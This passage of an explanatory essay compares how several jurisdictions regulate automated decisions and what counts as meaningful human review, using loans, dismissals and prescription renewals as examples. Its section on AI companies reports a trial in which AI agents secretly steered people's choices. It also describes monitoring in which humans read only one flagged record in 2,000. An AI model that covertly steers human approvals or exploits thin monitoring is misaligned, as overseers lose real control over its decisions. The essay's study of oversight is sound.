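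Under the British act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. Under the draft, organisations should assess the human role thoroughly and be cautious about letting a tool make final decisions instead of only analysing data.

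### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulations are more precise about what counts as human involvement. From 1 January 2027, they apply to existing uses of technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare. A business that uses such technology must notify people in advance, let them opt out, and explain on request how the technology works. Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out what a human reviewer must do for a decision to count as human:

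- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a lender's officers meet all three conditions, the program falls outside the definition and the lender owes applicants none of these duties. Otherwise, the lender owes all of them. This gives the lender a good reason to employ real reviewers, but also a reason to claim falsely that it does. It also means that an applicant may never learn that a program scored her if a qualified officer reviewed her file.

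A lender can also let the program decide, without offering an opt-out, if applicants can appeal to a person who meets the same three conditions. Many lenders will probably prefer this option, because handling appeals takes far less staff time than having people decide every application, and an opt-out would require lenders to maintain a second procedure for people who refuse the program.

The test covers authority and part of competence, two of the four conditions for effective review that a lender can check. But it sets no minimum review time and doesn't require evidence that the reviewer catches errors. An officer could pass it and still make the program's decisions worse, as most of the bail judges did.

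### Laws that still apply after a person has reviewed the decision

California has a separate law for discipline and dismissal, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to a summary in the National Law Review, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system's output to discipline or dismiss someone, and an employer that "primarily relies" on the output must have a person corroborate the decision.

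The reviewer may use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. The notice must name a contact who can answer questions, and the employee can ask for a description of her data that the system used. The law doesn't apply to workers whose union agreement clearly waives it, if the agreement also covers pay and working conditions and protects against algorithmic discrimination.

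Colorado's SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027, covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. After an adverse decision, the organisation has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language. The person affected can ask to correct inaccurate data, and can request meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". A Connecticut law on employment decisions, which took effect in October 2026, applies when the technology is a "substantial factor". According to the Mondaq guide, even genuine and independent review doesn't necessarily take a decision outside either law.

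For now, Colorado cannot fully enforce its law. A company had challenged the state's earlier AI act, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court approved an agreed order that also covers the law replacing it. The order bars the attorney general from investigating or prosecuting any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on the company's request for an injunction. The company must make that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations.

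For example, if Colorado adopted them on 15 December, the company would have until 12 January to file. If the court then ruled on 1 March, the attorney general could not act on violations up to 15 March, although the law would have applied since 1 January. The order leaves the law valid, so organisations still have to comply.

### Discretion and impact

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, a public authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An official has discretion if the law allows more than one outcome, as when an authority "may" close an unsafe restaurant. She has a margin of judgement if she must apply a term such as "suitable" and courts will only partly review how she applies it. A tax assessment usually has one correct answer, so the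 legislature can allow a computer to make it. A person must take part in any decision that involves discretion or a margin of judgement, even if a program would choose better.

Section 35a resembles the argument from legitimate authority, because the legislature has to approve the automation. But a decision can be hard without involving discretion. Whether someone lied on a benefit claim has only one right answer, so a legislature could in principle allow a program like Michigan's MiDAS to find fraud automatically. Another section of the German act offers some protection by requiring an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts that the person reports and the automatic procedure would miss. That would help someone whose form had no space to report an amputation, but not a claimant who never saw the questionnaire.

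Canada's federal government classifies systems by the impact of their decisions. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a department fills in a questionnaire about each system, and the total score places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Impact of the decision | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system alone |
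| II | Moderate, short-term and likely to be reversible | The system alone |
| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person makes the final decision |

This is close to the vertical axis of Dhar's map, but it also counts the public's losses. It doesn't use the horizontal axis, so a person must make the final decision at level III even when the system is highly accurate.

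The department can also lower a system's level by managing risk well. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for measures such as consultation and data checks, the government's scoring method reduces the system's impact score by 15 per cent. A system that starts at 55 per cent of the maximum score then falls below the 50 per cent boundary between levels III and II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. The decision may affect an applicant just as much as before, although better checks could make a wrong decision less likely.

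### A dismissal approved in thirty seconds

Suppose a private warehouse uses a program that scores packers by how many parcels they pack per hour and recommends dismissing anyone who scores below 50. One worker scores 41 because her scanner was faulty for two weeks, but nobody recorded the fault. Her manager opens the recommendation, looks at the score and approves the dismissal thirty seconds later. The table shows how each rule would probably apply if the warehouse were in that rule's jurisdiction and the rule were in effect.

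| Rule | Effect of the manager's approval | What the employer owes her | Where the wording leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably too little to avoid a "solely" automated decision | No automated dismissal unless an exception applies; human intervention and a chance to contest if it relies on a contract or consent | When a dismissal is "necessary" for a contract |
| UK 2025 Act | Probably not meaningful involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | What makes involvement "meaningful" |
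| California privacy regulations | Fails the test if he ignored other relevant information | Advance notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or human appeal | Which other information is "relevant" |
| California SB 947 | Does not corroborate the score | No dismissal based on the score unless a person corroborates it; written notice and a description of her data on request | When an employer "primarily relies" on a score |
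| Colorado SB 26-189 | Makes no difference if the score materially influenced the decision | Notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review on request | What is "commercially reasonable" |

The thirty-second approval probably would not count as adequate review under any of these rules. The rules differ more when the manager is careful. Suppose he spends half an hour reading the worker's evaluations and talking to her supervisor, has full authority to keep her on, and still decides to dismiss her. Because of his review, the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, its British counterpart and California's privacy rules probably would not apply. Colorado's law still applies if the score influenced him. SB 947's notice and corroboration duties depend on whether he relied primarily on the score.

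SB 947 does not define "primarily relies", which could mean at least three things. The score might have to be the largest single factor, or it might have to carry more than half of the weight. If the manager gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, and attendance and the supervisor's opinion 30 per cent each, the score meets the first test but not the second. A court might instead ask whether the employer would have dismissed the worker without the score. If the manager reads only the files that the program flags, he may have considered dismissing her only because of her score, however little weight he gave it afterwards.

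The burden of proof makes this doubt riskier for the employer. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system's output or that it met the review and notice requirements. A manager who writes down what he checked and why therefore protects the employer as well as the worker.

The corroboration requirement also has a weakness, because the manager may check the score against the data that produced it. In this case, the faulty scanner recorded too few parcels, which lowered the score, so the records and the score agree. He would discover the fault only if he used other evidence, such as an interview with the worker or her supervisor. The law permits this but doesn't clearly require it.

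A violation carries a civil penalty of $500. If a proper review costs the employer $30 of a manager's time, and getting caught skipping it leads to one penalty, reviewing is cheaper once the chance of getting caught exceeds 6 per cent. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, so an employer that routinely skips reviews risks much more. Workers have no direct right to sue under the law, but they may try to bring claims through a California statute that lets employees enforce the labour code.

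It is slightly uncertain whether Colorado's law covers dismissals. Some commentators think it applies only to hiring, but the Mondaq guide favors a broader reading because the law defines "consumer" to include current employees and lists employment among the areas it covers. A comparison of state employment laws in the National Law Review confirms that California's privacy regulations name termination as a significant decision.

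The German and Canadian rules would matter only if the employer were a public body. Dismissing a German civil servant for poor performance would normally involve judgement, so section 35a would not allow the authority to fully automate it. But section 35a restricts only full automation and does not specify how much an official has to do, so a manager's brief approval might satisfy it and still fail the GDPR's test. A Canadian federal department would probably have to rate a dismissal system at level III or above, which would require a person to make the final decision. A thirty-second approval might formally meet that requirement.

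### Utah's prescription renewals

All these rules treat human judgement as a safeguard. Taft expects this policy to face a challenge as AI improves, because people may not stay better than machines at making the decisions society wants. Utah has begun testing the opposite approach in medicine. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement that lets a program from the health-technology company Doctronic renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

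The agreement is a temporary exemption from normal state rules. The program can renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines but cannot start a new treatment. The pilot excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the program handles that class alone. The program refers uncertain cases to a doctor. The state has thus combined a limit on the harm from errors with triage and a trial period.

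The 250 checks can detect frequent errors but not rare ones. Even if the doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250, by a standard calculation the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 per cent, or 120 in 10,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1 per cent, doctors would need to find none in about 3,000 checks.

Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its program's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. This is weak evidence about renewals because the task is different and the figure comes from the company. Agreement also doesn't show that the program or the doctors were right. A better test would follow patients after their renewals, count harmful renewals and missed warning signs, and compare the results with those of patients whose doctors renewed the same medicines. It should also count patients who ran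 out of medicine while waiting for a doctor, since delays can harm patients.

### Decisions that AI companies reserve for people

Most of these laws protect individuals from decisions about them. A company's decision whether to release a powerful AI system may affect millions of people without being about any of them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, they examined how far the companies that build the most capable AI systems have delegated their own research and development to AI agents.

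Their November 2026 report found that people still set the direction of research and approve consequential steps, such as releasing a system. But it is unclear which of these decisions the companies commit to leaving to people, however capable their AI agents become. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is considering requiring human review and approval of "certain decisions", but has not specified which ones.

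Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a list of reserved decisions could include approving an expensive training run, using a system inside the company, releasing it to the public, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and pausing development because of a risk. They want a US government body to develop a standard under which companies disclose their lists. Each company would choose which decisions to reserve, so it could comply by publishing a very short list, but governments and the public would at least be able to see that the list was short.

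A list is also not enough if people only ratify what AI agents propose. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, participants chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. This figure doesn't measure the agent's influence, because it doesn't show how often participants would have chosen that option anyway. It does show that a person's formal approval may reveal little about who shaped a decision.

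The proposed test would give the people who approve decisions reserved for humans some deliberately flawed proposals and measure how many they reject. Other high-risk fields already use similar tests. American airport security officers see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers already know. None of the laws on individual decisions requires measuring whether reviewers catch errors, as this test would. A company would also have to include sound proposals, because someone who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

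Reviewing individual actions is already largely automated. Anthropic reports that its monitoring programs flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Most flags may be false alarms, and automated filters select the records that people see, so the low figure does not prove that oversight is poor. But people can catch a filter's mistake only if it appears in one of those 50 records or they notice it in another way. Anthropic has not extensively tested the human stage of this process.

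Apollo also tests companies' monitoring systems, so it would benefit from requirements for more testing. But the central finding doesn't depend on Apollo's judgement, because a company could refute it by publishing a list of the decisions it reserves for people.

### General rules or rules for each sector

Legislators disagree about whether one rule should cover every kind of decision. Article 22 applies the same test to loans, dismissals and welfare claims, while SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal. In a 2023 policy paper, the British government favoured leaving AI mainly to existing regulators because, it said, they understand how their sectors use it.

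The best argument for a general rule is that it leaves fewer gaps. Suppose the warehouse keeps its worker but uses her score to give her fewer shifts. SB 947 may not apply, unless a court treats the cut as discipline. California's broader privacy rules cover the allocation of work, so the employer would still have to give her notice and an explanation, although an exception might excuse it from offering an opt-out. A general rule also covers new uses of algorithms immediately, without workers having to wait for legislators to write a rule for their sector.

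A general rule has to use general words, so organisations and courts have to work out what counts as meaningful review in each setting. California's privacy regulations, for example, require reviewers to consider any other "relevant" information. SB 947 deals only with employment, so it can name supervisors' evaluations and witness interviews, and Utah can specify which medicines a program may renew. Inspectors can check compliance with specific instructions like these much more easily.

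Sector rules can also overlap. A Californian employer that uses a score to dismiss someone may face three legal thresholds. The state's rules on employment discrimination apply even if the technology only facilitates the decision, its privacy rules apply if the technology substantially replaces human judgement, and SB 947 imposes duties if the employer relies primarily on it. Complying with SB 947's notice requirements satisfies similar requirements in other state laws, but does not exempt the employer from the privacy rules.

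Some of these disputes disappear if the duties apply no matter who or what makes the decision. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform must give reasons when it removes a user's content or suspends an account for breaking its rules, whether a person or a program decided. It must also disclose any use of automation. If employment law worked the same way, the packer could demand the reasons for her dismissal without first proving that her employer relied "solely" or "primarily" on the score.

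This approach suits duties to give reasons, correct records and hear appeals, which people may need after any bad decision. It would not settle which decisions a person has to make, because that depends on the setting, including whether the decision involves mercy or blame, whether anyone can reverse it, and what a reviewer could find out that the program could not. A legislature could therefore apply the duties to explain and correct decisions to all sectors, and leave sector rules to specify who decides and what evidence they must check. Sectors without such a rule would still need a default, and Canada's four levels of impact provide one that does not depend on how much a manager did before approving the decision.
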